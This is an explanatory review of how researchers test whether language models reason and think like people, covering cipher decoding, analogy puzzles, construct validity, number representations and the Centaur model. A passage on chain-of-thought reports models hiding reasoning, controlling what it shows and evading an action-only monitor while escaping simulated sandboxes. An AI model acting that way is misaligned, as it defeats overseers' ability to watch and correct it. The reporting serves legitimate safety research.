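The first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second how probable that answer is as a piece of text. The second factor can matter only when the decoder is imperfect, because for a perfect decoder only one answer fits. One test sentence said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 the two words differ by one letter: "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's imperfect decoding favours "chanted" by 10 to 1, but that "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Together, the two factors then favour "changed" by 5 to 1.

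For the main test, the team took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less likely versions of each. They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, then shuffled the result:

- "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. This rules out simply moving each letter back 13 places, which would work equally well on all three sets. It also counts against following that procedure with occasional random letter errors, which would spoil about as many sentences in each set. Spelling was not the problem either, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly.

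In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the same team varied the shift. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in web text, and fewer than 3 per cent at any other shift. Its wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations, including "To be or not to be". That fits the formula, because a model that gets almost no information from the input can rely only on P(answer). Claude 3 did well at some rare shifts, so its method seems to have been more general. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

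### Separating four procedures

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked models to write out the decoding one letter at a time before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then got 32 per cent of seven-letter words right on average over all 25 shifts. The average fits many explanations, but the pattern across shifts and words fits fewer:

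| Procedure | What it predicts | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule exactly | 100 per cent at every shift | Far below 100 per cent |
| Apply the rule, with a chance of error at each step | Accuracy falls as the steps increase | Generally fell, then rose from shift 20 to 25 |
| Recall familiar ciphers | High accuracy only at common shifts | A spike at 13 |
| Favour likely answers | Higher accuracy for likely words | From 26 per cent for unlikely words to 70 for likely ones |

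The rise after 20 makes sense if the model could go either way round the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 25 takes 25 steps backwards but only one step forwards, so a shift of k needs

min(k, 26 − k) steps

By this count, a shift of 13 needs the most steps and should be the hardest, yet accuracy jumped there. Error-prone step-by-step decoding therefore can't fully explain the results, and neither can memory, because GPT-4 also decoded some words at rare shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined error-prone reasoning with memory and a preference for likely answers. Their experiment doesn't show whether separate circuits or a single mechanism produced these three effects.

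### What later models do

GPT-4's figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the same tests to OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

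A near-perfect score can hide an effect that a harder test would reveal. When the sentences were likely, o1 decoded ciphers that shift letters by 12 and 13 places about equally well, but when they were less likely, it did better at 13. The number of tokens it generated while reasoning was a second measure. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100 and 99.9 per cent), but used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

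Results from 2026 are patchier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating task instructions, which helped most at uncommon shifts, including for some weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its lowest setting. The instructions made GPT-4o worse, and it often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026), Sweigart informally tested several chat assistants on one coded message, and GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all decoded it. The message was ordinary English in rot-13, the easiest combination for a model that relies on familiar text. A test of whether the newest models still favour likely answers would need rare shifts, improbable sentences and enough difficulty to cause some errors. It would also have to prevent the models from running code, since a short program can decode any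 shift exactly.

### The dispute over analogies

Researchers have used similar changes to argue about whether models can reason by analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" (Most people answer i j k m.) GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on these puzzles, and the average of 40 students on grids of digits with a missing cell, modelled on a standard intelligence test. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of letter puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve a broad range of new problems by analogy.

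But such letter puzzles appear on web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned patterns specific to the ordinary alphabet. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposes a general check, which is to change a convention the task assumes but keep the reasoning the same. The model should still succeed if its procedure is general, and fail if it depends on the convention.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet, included the new order in the prompt and made each step skip a letter. Their alphabet began x y l k w b, so x y l k became x y l b, skipping w. In four of the six types of puzzle, GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent right, while 121 students did about as well as with the normal alphabet. GPT-3 did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter.

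Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the changed puzzles required counting through an unfamiliar list, which models did badly. They let a version of GPT-4 run code, which it mostly used to look up letters' positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's. Without code it did much worse. This supports their explanation, but the version with code also usually wrote out its reasoning at length, while the version without code had to give only the answer, so the written reasoning may have helped too.

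Counting can't easily explain a further result. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went back to the grids of digits, where the missing cell had always been at the bottom right, and moved it to a random position. They also tried replacing the digits with other symbols:

| | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
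|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4's performance didn't depend on the digits themselves, so memorised number patterns are unlikely to explain it. Performance varied with which cell was empty, perhaps because filling in the last cell amounts to continuing a text. Misreading the format doesn't explain this variation, since GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine positions when asked.

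These results count against a robust general ability in the GPT models tested, at least when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and the largest Llama model broadly matched people on tasks that required carrying a meaning over to new material, but that GPT-3 did poorly. The claim about GPT-3 was probably premature, but these findings don't rule out the ability in its successors.

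### Competence and performance

The two sides partly disagreed about what a failure means. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child who can add may fail a sum because the question is badly worded. Similarly, a task can make a competent model look incompetent if it also demands something other than the ability being tested. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters in their cipher task with numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic, and the letters had caused its errors. In a more extreme case, from Sweigart's test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to answer because a safety filter paused the conversation, and it would be a mistake to mark that as a failure to decode.

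Familiar material has the opposite effect. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", which a model should complete with "George Orwell". A model might give that answer just because *1984* and Orwell often occur together. The researchers therefore removed items that a model could complete without the first pair, and also items where it couldn't identify who wrote the books. The remaining items are a fairer test of whether the model can work out a relation and apply it.

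Story puzzles have a similar weakness. In one that Lewis and Mitchell examined, the original story is about a hungry mule that can't reach some pears, and the matching story is about a girl who can't afford some records. The matching story has the same cause and effect as the original, but also follows it almost sentence by sentence, so a model could pick it by its wording. GPT-4 was also right more often when the matching story was the first answer option (89 per cent) than when it was the second (61 per cent). To control for order in their own story puzzles, Lee and colleagues asked each question in both orders and required both answers to be correct.

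*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares such tests to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably doubt that the student understands arithmetic. The argument assumes that anyone with an ability will use it reliably on every task for which it is enough, which is too strong an assumption even for people. The argument is more useful for comparing explanations of a failure. If a model fails after a change, researchers should ask whether the change added a new demand, and test that demand separately.

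*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* points out that researchers often apply the distinction to models in one direction only, attributing successes to shortcuts but accepting failures as proof that an ability is missing. Hodel and West note that adults outscore children on reasoning tests, but nobody concludes from this that children can't reason.

### Does a test measure what it names?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" benchmark made up only of familiar logic puzzles might measure memory instead. Even if it measured logic well, it would leave out other kinds of reasoning, such as planning.

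*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity. On the causal account, a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning ability exists in the model and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. On the nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers, a construct such as reasoning ability gets its meaning from its relations to other things. For example, a theory might predict that people who are good at continuing number sequences also tend to be good at logic, and somewhat better than average at holding information in memory. A test is valid if its scores fit such a network of relations.

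This approach doesn't require anyone to find "reasoning" among a model's weights, which Freiesleben thinks interpretability research is far from doing. Its weakness is that the best-supported networks come from studies of people, and Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may turn out differently. Another problem is that larger models tend to do better at most things, so when models are compared, scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests have little in common.

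Some tests ask for an explanation as well as an answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes puzzles in which people and models transform a coloured grid and state the rule they used. The researchers judged the rules by hand, so they could identify when a correct grid came with a faulty rule or a wrong grid with a sound one.

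Many everyday judgements have no answer key, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers can't measure how closely models match people on them. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from cognitive science, including questions about how much blame each person deserves for a bad outcome. It compared the models' average responses with people's using R², the square of the correlation. The best model reached 0.59 on text experiments, while the R² between two halves of the human participants was 0.93. Newer and larger models matched people more closely, but this match improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests.

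### Can a model's own account be evidence?

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is also generated text, and it can be wrong. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in an addition it had done another way. Similarly, a model that gives a correct rule for a puzzle has shown that it can formulate the rule, but it may not have used that rule to find the answer.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering is more likely to be part of the process that produces the answer, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. In Sweigart's test, the DeepSeek model worked through the message letter by letter before replying. It could still have recognised whole words and filled in the letters to match. Giving it an unlikely word such as "chanted" could test this, as could altering one letter in the written steps to see whether the answer changes. Illegible steps can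 matter too. Some reasoning models produce partly illegible text, and their accuracy drops sharply when they can use only the legible parts.

Even when written reasoning affects an answer, it may omit much of the computation. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first phase of training. If that continues, a step's absence from the written reasoning will become weaker evidence that the model didn't take it.

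The institute also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A researcher can therefore study the reasoning text as behaviour instead of trusting it as an accurate report. McCoy and colleagues did this with o1, whose reasoning OpenAI hid from users, by using the length of the reasoning to see which tasks took more work. Comparing these lengths with people's response times would also require a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how the two correspond.

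Written reasoning remains useful for safety, despite these limits. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts, and the institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

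## What makes a claimed resemblance to human cognition testable?

People can say which of two numbers is larger more quickly when the numbers are far apart, like 2 and 9, than when they are close, like 8 and 9. Psychologists explain this by a mental number line, on which neighbouring numbers are easy to confuse. Language models show some of the same patterns. Concluding from this that they have a mental number line too is an argument by analogy, and in the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out how to examine such arguments.

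Her method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes, starts with a table that has a column for each system. Known similarities make up the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy contains whatever nobody has checked yet. A table for the number line might look like this:

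| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Compare numbers faster when they are further apart | Represent numbers less similarly when they are further apart |
| Known difference | Have some sense of quantity before they can speak | Learn about numbers mainly from text |
| Not yet tested | Compare numbers by their positions on a mental line, according to the usual theory | Unknown |

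The last row shows what to test. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, but nobody knew whether they would attract lightning. Franklin thought they probably would and called for an experiment.

Hesse required a causal connection between the shared properties and the one being inferred, and no known essential difference, however many similarities there were. For example, physicists once treated heat as a kind of fluid. By her standard the analogy failed when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. The encyclopedia objects that both conditions are too strict. Franklin knew of no causal connection, and what counts as essential depends on what one wants to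 infer. The fact that a model learned numbers from text may matter little if the question is how it spaces them, but a great deal if the question is how children learn to count.

### Two clocks that agree

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) describes two imaginary mantelpiece clocks that look the same and always show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. Someone who had opened only the clock with the chip would be wrong to conclude that the other also contained one. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

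Guest and Martin argue that researchers who compare neural networks with people often reason like this:

- If a model works as people do, its behaviour will match theirs.
- Its behaviour matches theirs.
- Therefore, it works as people do.

A match between a model and people doesn't prove that the model works as people do, because something else could also produce the match. Inferring otherwise is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. A mismatch would show that the model does not work as people do, provided the test was fair. But Guest and Martin observe that researchers rarely draw this conclusion. When an image-recognition network confidently identifies a pattern of stripes as a familiar object, researchers usually say the network needs different training.

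A match can still be evidence. Its strength depends on the ratio

P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism)

Two working clocks show the same time whatever mechanism each one uses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence about the mechanism. An ordinary clockwork clock stops if nobody winds it for a month, while a digital one keeps going. If we leave both clocks alone for a month and both stop, that is much better evidence that both are clockwork.

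Multiple realisability doesn't make every possible mechanism equally likely. Each added requirement for a clock, such as running for a month without winding, reduces the number of designs that could meet them all. Similarly, fewer mechanisms could make a model match people in many different experiments than in just one.

### Linking a model's numbers to human behaviour

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, divide a comparison between models and people into four stages:

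1. Adapt the task so that the model and the people do equivalent things. Webb, Holyoak and Lu did this when they turned a picture-based intelligence test into grids of digits for GPT-3.
2. State the linking hypothesis, the rule that maps a quantity in the model to a measurement of people.
3. Compare the two, paying most attention to the conditions on which rival theories disagree. A high average match can hide a failure on exactly those conditions.
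4. Repeat the comparison with other models, or with altered versions of the same one, to find out what the match depends on. A match in one model shows only that a match is possible.

Shah and colleagues consider the second stage the most important. A model does the same amount of computation to produce one token whether the question is about 2 and 9 or about 8 and 9, so its running time can't stand in for a person's response time. Researchers have to use something else, and they have several options:

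| Linking hypothesis | What researchers measure in the model | What they compare it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Distance between the activations for two numbers | Response times, or ratings of similarity | The result can change with the layer and the measure of distance |
| Surprisal | How improbable the model finds the answer | Response times | Different models and wordings give different values |
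| Prompting | The model's answers to the questions people were asked | People's answers | Wording matters, and some models tend to answer "yes" |
| Reasoning length | Number of tokens written before the answer | Response times or effort | Length may reflect style, or the answer may already be settled |

Surprisal has a simple formula:

surprisal = −log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives an answer, is the same quantity that training reduces. Suppose we ask a model whether 2 or 9 is larger, and it gives "9" a probability of 0.98. The surprisal is 0.02. If the probability falls to 0.80 when the choice is between 8 and 9, the surprisal is 0.22. Under the linking hypothesis that people respond more slowly when surprisal is higher, we predict that they will take longer over the second question. Researchers use the same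 rule to predict how long people take to read each word of a text, but larger models don't always predict reading times better.

The choice of linking hypothesis can decide the result. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3's confidence in its answers as a substitute for response time. When GPT-3 was asked directly which of two numbers was larger, its confidence in the right answer was so high that no effect of distance could show up, though one might still have appeared in its activations. Conversely, activations may be spaced like a number line even if the model never uses that spacing to compare numbers. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing a claimed resemblance under several linking hypotheses. If the results agree, they are less likely to come from the choice of measure.

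### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Her blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) also sets a minimum standard, that data fitting a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

Popular tests can fall short even of this. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, examined a set of sentences used to test whether models follow grammatical structure when they match a verb to its subject. In two thirds of the sentences, the verb came right after the subject. In the rest, another noun came in between, as in "The niece of the senators has left". The subject was always the first noun, so a model could get every item right by matching the verb to the first noun, with no grasp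 of structure. The paper also cites a multiple-choice test about pictures, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Models scored 65.7 per cent on the full test and 52.9 per cent when they saw only the answer options.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of severe testing to image-recognition networks. One example starts with a 1996 study in which people learned to recognise simple figures made of connected lines. The experimenters then altered the figures. In some, they moved one line from above its neighbour to below it, or the other way round, which changed a relation between the parts but left most of the image the same. In others, they moved two lines, which changed more of the image but kept all such relations. Across five experiments, people often mistook the figures with two moved lines for the originals,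 but rarely those with one moved line.

A network that recognised the figures as people do should make the same mistakes. Researchers later trained networks on the figures, but these networks mistook both kinds for the original, even after extra training on relations of this sort. They seemed to rely on the parts and ignore the arrangement. Testing accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this, because the parts of a photographed object are usually in their normal arrangement.

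Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise benchmarks that rank networks by how well they predict data from brains and behaviour. The best known is Brain-Score. Some of its behavioural data come from experiments that tested how much networks rely on shape, for instance by comparing photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score averages the results over all conditions, so a network's score doesn't show whether line drawings affected it as they affect people.

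Researchers who work on Brain-Score replied that the critics had no better model to offer, and that modelling one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They defended public benchmarks as a way to compare all models on the same terms, and said they were adding new comparisons with people. A shared benchmark has an advantage here, because a critic who chooses the experiments can choose ones that networks fail. A benchmark could also include the line figures, as long as it scores the difference between the two kinds of alteration and not just average accuracy. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers mentions a recent Brain-Score competition to design tests that models fail, but says that journals still prefer to publish findings of similarity.

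Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept many of the failures but regard them as a snapshot of a fast-moving technology. Earlier networks, for example, labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they relied on texture, but some later ones rely on shape about as much as people do. Wichmann and his co-authors want models that both predict and explain, and they point out that most psychological theories of object recognition can't take a photograph as input, which makes them hard to test on real images.

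A failure by one generation of networks doesn't show what later ones will do. But removing one difference between a network and people may leave the underlying mechanism as unlike the human one as before. Bowers and colleagues describe a network that researchers had trained to favour shape. When it had to learn new categories that it could identify by shape or by another cue, such as the colour of one segment, it relied on the other cue, even when the researchers kept 49 of its 50 layers fixed. People who learned the same categories relied on shape.

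### Demanding too much resemblance

The opposite mistake is to deny that a model has an ability because it doesn't do the task as a person would. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach, and it still got the correct answer, 95. We need separate evidence for whether a model can do a task and whether it does the task the way people do.

Human mistakes are evidence about the second claim. Children who are learning English sometimes say "feeled" instead of "felt". Kodner and colleagues cite studies in which such errors occurred at rates of 5 to 10 per cent. The reverse error, such as "wang" for "winged", occurred at a rate of only about 0.2 per cent. According to their review, neural networks had not reproduced this imbalance in decades of attempts. That counts against those networks as theories of how children learn verbs, but a network that always produces "felt"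 may still have learned the past tense. Similarly, a superhuman ability such as perfect memory for thousands of words makes a model a poor account of human memory without making it worse at remembering.

The word "understanding" makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and propose three kinds that researchers can look for inside a model:

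- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers greatly amplified it, Claude claimed to be the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects facts and keeps track of them as they change. Researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its activations represented the position of the discs. When they altered this representation, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
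- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Their example is the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz want to separate the concept of understanding from the way people understand, but they don't conclude that models understand as people do. A model runs many mechanisms at once, from general methods to shallow rules of thumb, and the shallow ones can determine its output. For instance, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible. People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding them.

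The proposal usefully requires anyone who says a model "understands" something to name a mechanism that others can look for. But it is easy to satisfy. The clock-arithmetic transformer has principled understanding in this sense, though it can only add on one particular clock. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing a rule learned in training from the ability to work out a new rule for a new problem. A claim that a model understands arithmetic should therefore specify the kind of understanding and the range of problems.

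### A checklist, applied to the mental number line

Psychologists infer the spacing of the human number line from three effects, which *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reviews. People compare two numbers faster when the difference between them is larger (the distance effect). For the same difference, they are faster with small numbers, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9 (the size effect). They are also faster when the larger number is a greater multiple of the smaller (the ratio effect). A line with logarithmic spacing would explain all three, because the distance between two numbers on it depends only on their ratio:

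distance = log(larger) − log(smaller) = log(larger / smaller)

With natural logarithms, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, but 8 and 9 are only 0.12 apart. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found all three effects in language models, with similarity as the linking hypothesis. Whether those models have a human-like number line depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Level: which of Marr's levels is the claim about? If it is only that models and people both find the larger number, a pocket calculator meets it too. The interesting claim is at the algorithmic level, that models compare numbers by their positions on a compressed line.

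2. Mapping: what in the model corresponds to response time? Researchers who use the distance between activations should choose the layer and the measure of distance before they see the results. They should then check whether the model's confidence shows the same effects, on questions hard enough to make it less than certain. One option, which *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* tried with GPT-3, is to give the two numbers as the values of x and y.

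3. Diagnostic contrast: which cases would separate a number line from something else? The main alternative is spelling. The numbers 199 and 999 differ in one digit, while 199 and 200 differ in all three, so a model that went by spelling would treat 199 as closer to 999. On a number line it is far closer to 200. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) compared both accounts with the similarities that models assigned to pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and found signs of both. The influence of spelling doesn't by itself make models unlike people, since a leading theory of human number processing includes separate codes for digits, words and quantities.

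4. Rival model: could something simpler produce the same effects? *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a fairly simple network that reproduces the distance and ratio effects for the digits 1 to 9, so the effects alone can't identify the mechanism in a large language model. Word frequency is another possibility. Small numbers are more common in text, which might be enough to cause a size effect. When the GPT-3 study asked about the sizes of animals, it guarded against this problem by using animals with about equally common names.

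5. Intervention: does moving a number along the proposed line change the model's comparisons as predicted? If researchers shift the activation for 7 towards the one for 3, the model should find it easier to choose between that number and 8. Its answers about whether the number is odd should stay the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark did a related experiment on addition when they replaced GPT-J's number vectors with points on a helix. The line in that helix has equal steps, however, not logarithmic ones. GPT-J might use a different representation to compare numbers, which only an experiment on comparison could show.

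6. Range: which numbers, models and people does the claim cover? GPT-3 showed a distance effect for sizes but not for months or letters of the alphabet. Effects found with single digits may not extend to decimals or negative numbers. People also differ from one another, and children from adults, so a match with the average adult leaves open whether a model captures those differences.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that some models represent the sizes of numbers with spacing similar to that in humans. To show that these models also compare numbers as people do, researchers would need to predict a model's comparisons in cases where spelling and word frequency favor a different answer, and then change those comparisons by shifting how the numbers are represented along the model's number line.

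## Does a model that predicts human behaviour think as people do?

The language model Centaur covers far more than the mental number line, which concerns one ability. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than nearly all the psychological models they compared it with. They called it a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which would explain memory, learning, decision-making and the rest of the mind together.

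A model can predict behaviour well without being a cognitive theory, because a theory must also explain which processes produce the behaviour. Centaur might predict people's choices in familiar experiments but fail in new ones. It might also succeed in both and still be a poor substitute for human participants. Even if it were a good substitute, it might work quite differently from a human mind.

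### Training on ten million choices

The training data, called Psych-101, cover about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. The team rewrote each participant's session as text. For a game with two slot machines, the text gives the instructions and then lists which machine the person chose each time and how many points they received. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and kept its weights fixed. They added new weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only those. Only errors in predicting people's responses counted in training.

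They trained on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10 per cent. The score was the average surprisal (−log p) of the choices that people actually made:

| | Average score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The cognitive models were 14 existing models from psychology and statistics, each suited to certain tasks. One was based on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment.

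### Where the advantage comes from

When Centaur predicts a participant's tenth choice, its prompt includes the first nine. Those choices can help it predict the tenth even if it ignores the task, since someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu removed the task from the prompt, but did worse than them on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

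An analysis by Binz and colleagues suggests the same. In two experiments on decisions about money, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the participant's other choices, and it no longer outperformed the cognitive models but only matched them. The comparison also put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit them to each participant, but here they used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the prompt.

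Liu and Ding (2025) of Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They used the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. The researchers altered the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of every trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text said.
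- They removed everything except the participant's key presses.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with either of the first two changes, and on two tasks with only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with only the key presses is the most informative, because a list of key presses contains nothing about trees or gardens, so Centaur's lead there can hardly come from modelling how people learn about them. The result with the instruction to output J is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict the participant, and if the record shows someone who often pressed another key, the best prediction is that this person will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also took some account of the task, since its predictions were significantly better with the original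 text than with any altered version.

None of this undermines the claim that Centaur predicts the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments. But the size of its lead over the cognitive models does not measure how much better it captures the psychology of a task.

### How far does it generalise?

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Ding comparing Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. The comparison fits the shortcuts, but a model that had merely memorised its training data would fail on new experiments, and Centaur often didn't. Binz and colleagues tried it on three kinds of change:

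| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm" | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the usual two-step task, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien, who may give them treasure. Changing the story leaves this structure intact. Centaur's lead over the cognitive model on Maggie's farm was large partly because the cognitive model predicted poorly. Its parameters came from a task with two options, and its score was close to the 1.10 that guessing among three would give. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than Llama in five of six further experiments, and the difference in the sixth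 could have been chance.

Centaur did less well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and the rule changes without warning. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that a model designed for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Centaur therefore generalises, but unevenly, and the evidence is strongest for variations on tasks it had seen.

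### Can it stand in for participants?

A psychologist who wants to try out an experiment before paying participants needs a model that can produce a whole session by itself, which is harder than predicting one choice at a time. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the rates swap. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most people most of the time, because they rarely switch, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch, even after the rates swap.

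Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in Centaur. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted to the swap less than Llama, and in some runs it never changed machines. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, but people are known to switch in such games. In the card-sorting test, Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of current ones far more often than the human participants did.

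Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, with better results. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and, by the team's measure, explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better machine, and found that this did not change with the number of remaining choices as it does in people. The teams measured different things, so both could be right, but similar earnings don't guarantee similar behaviour.

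In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur tests that no person could pass. It recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, and it responded in one millisecond when asked to.

The digit result is stronger evidence than the one-millisecond response time. Psych-101 includes tests of memory for digits, so Centaur had seen how people perform on them, yet nothing in the model imposes a human limit. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicts response times as text, so they don't show how quickly the model works. The one-millisecond answer does show that Centaur will report a reaction time that no person could have. Both requests are very unlike anything in the original experiments, so a narrower claim about Centaur could still be true. But the results refute Binz and colleagues' claim that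 it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

### Does it share a mechanism with people?

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could not be a theory of cognition, however well it predicts behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but if people did, Centaur could probably have learned to predict that just as well. If its predictions were poor, nobody would know whether the cause was the training data, the architecture or one of 70 billion weights, and no idea about the mind would have been refuted.

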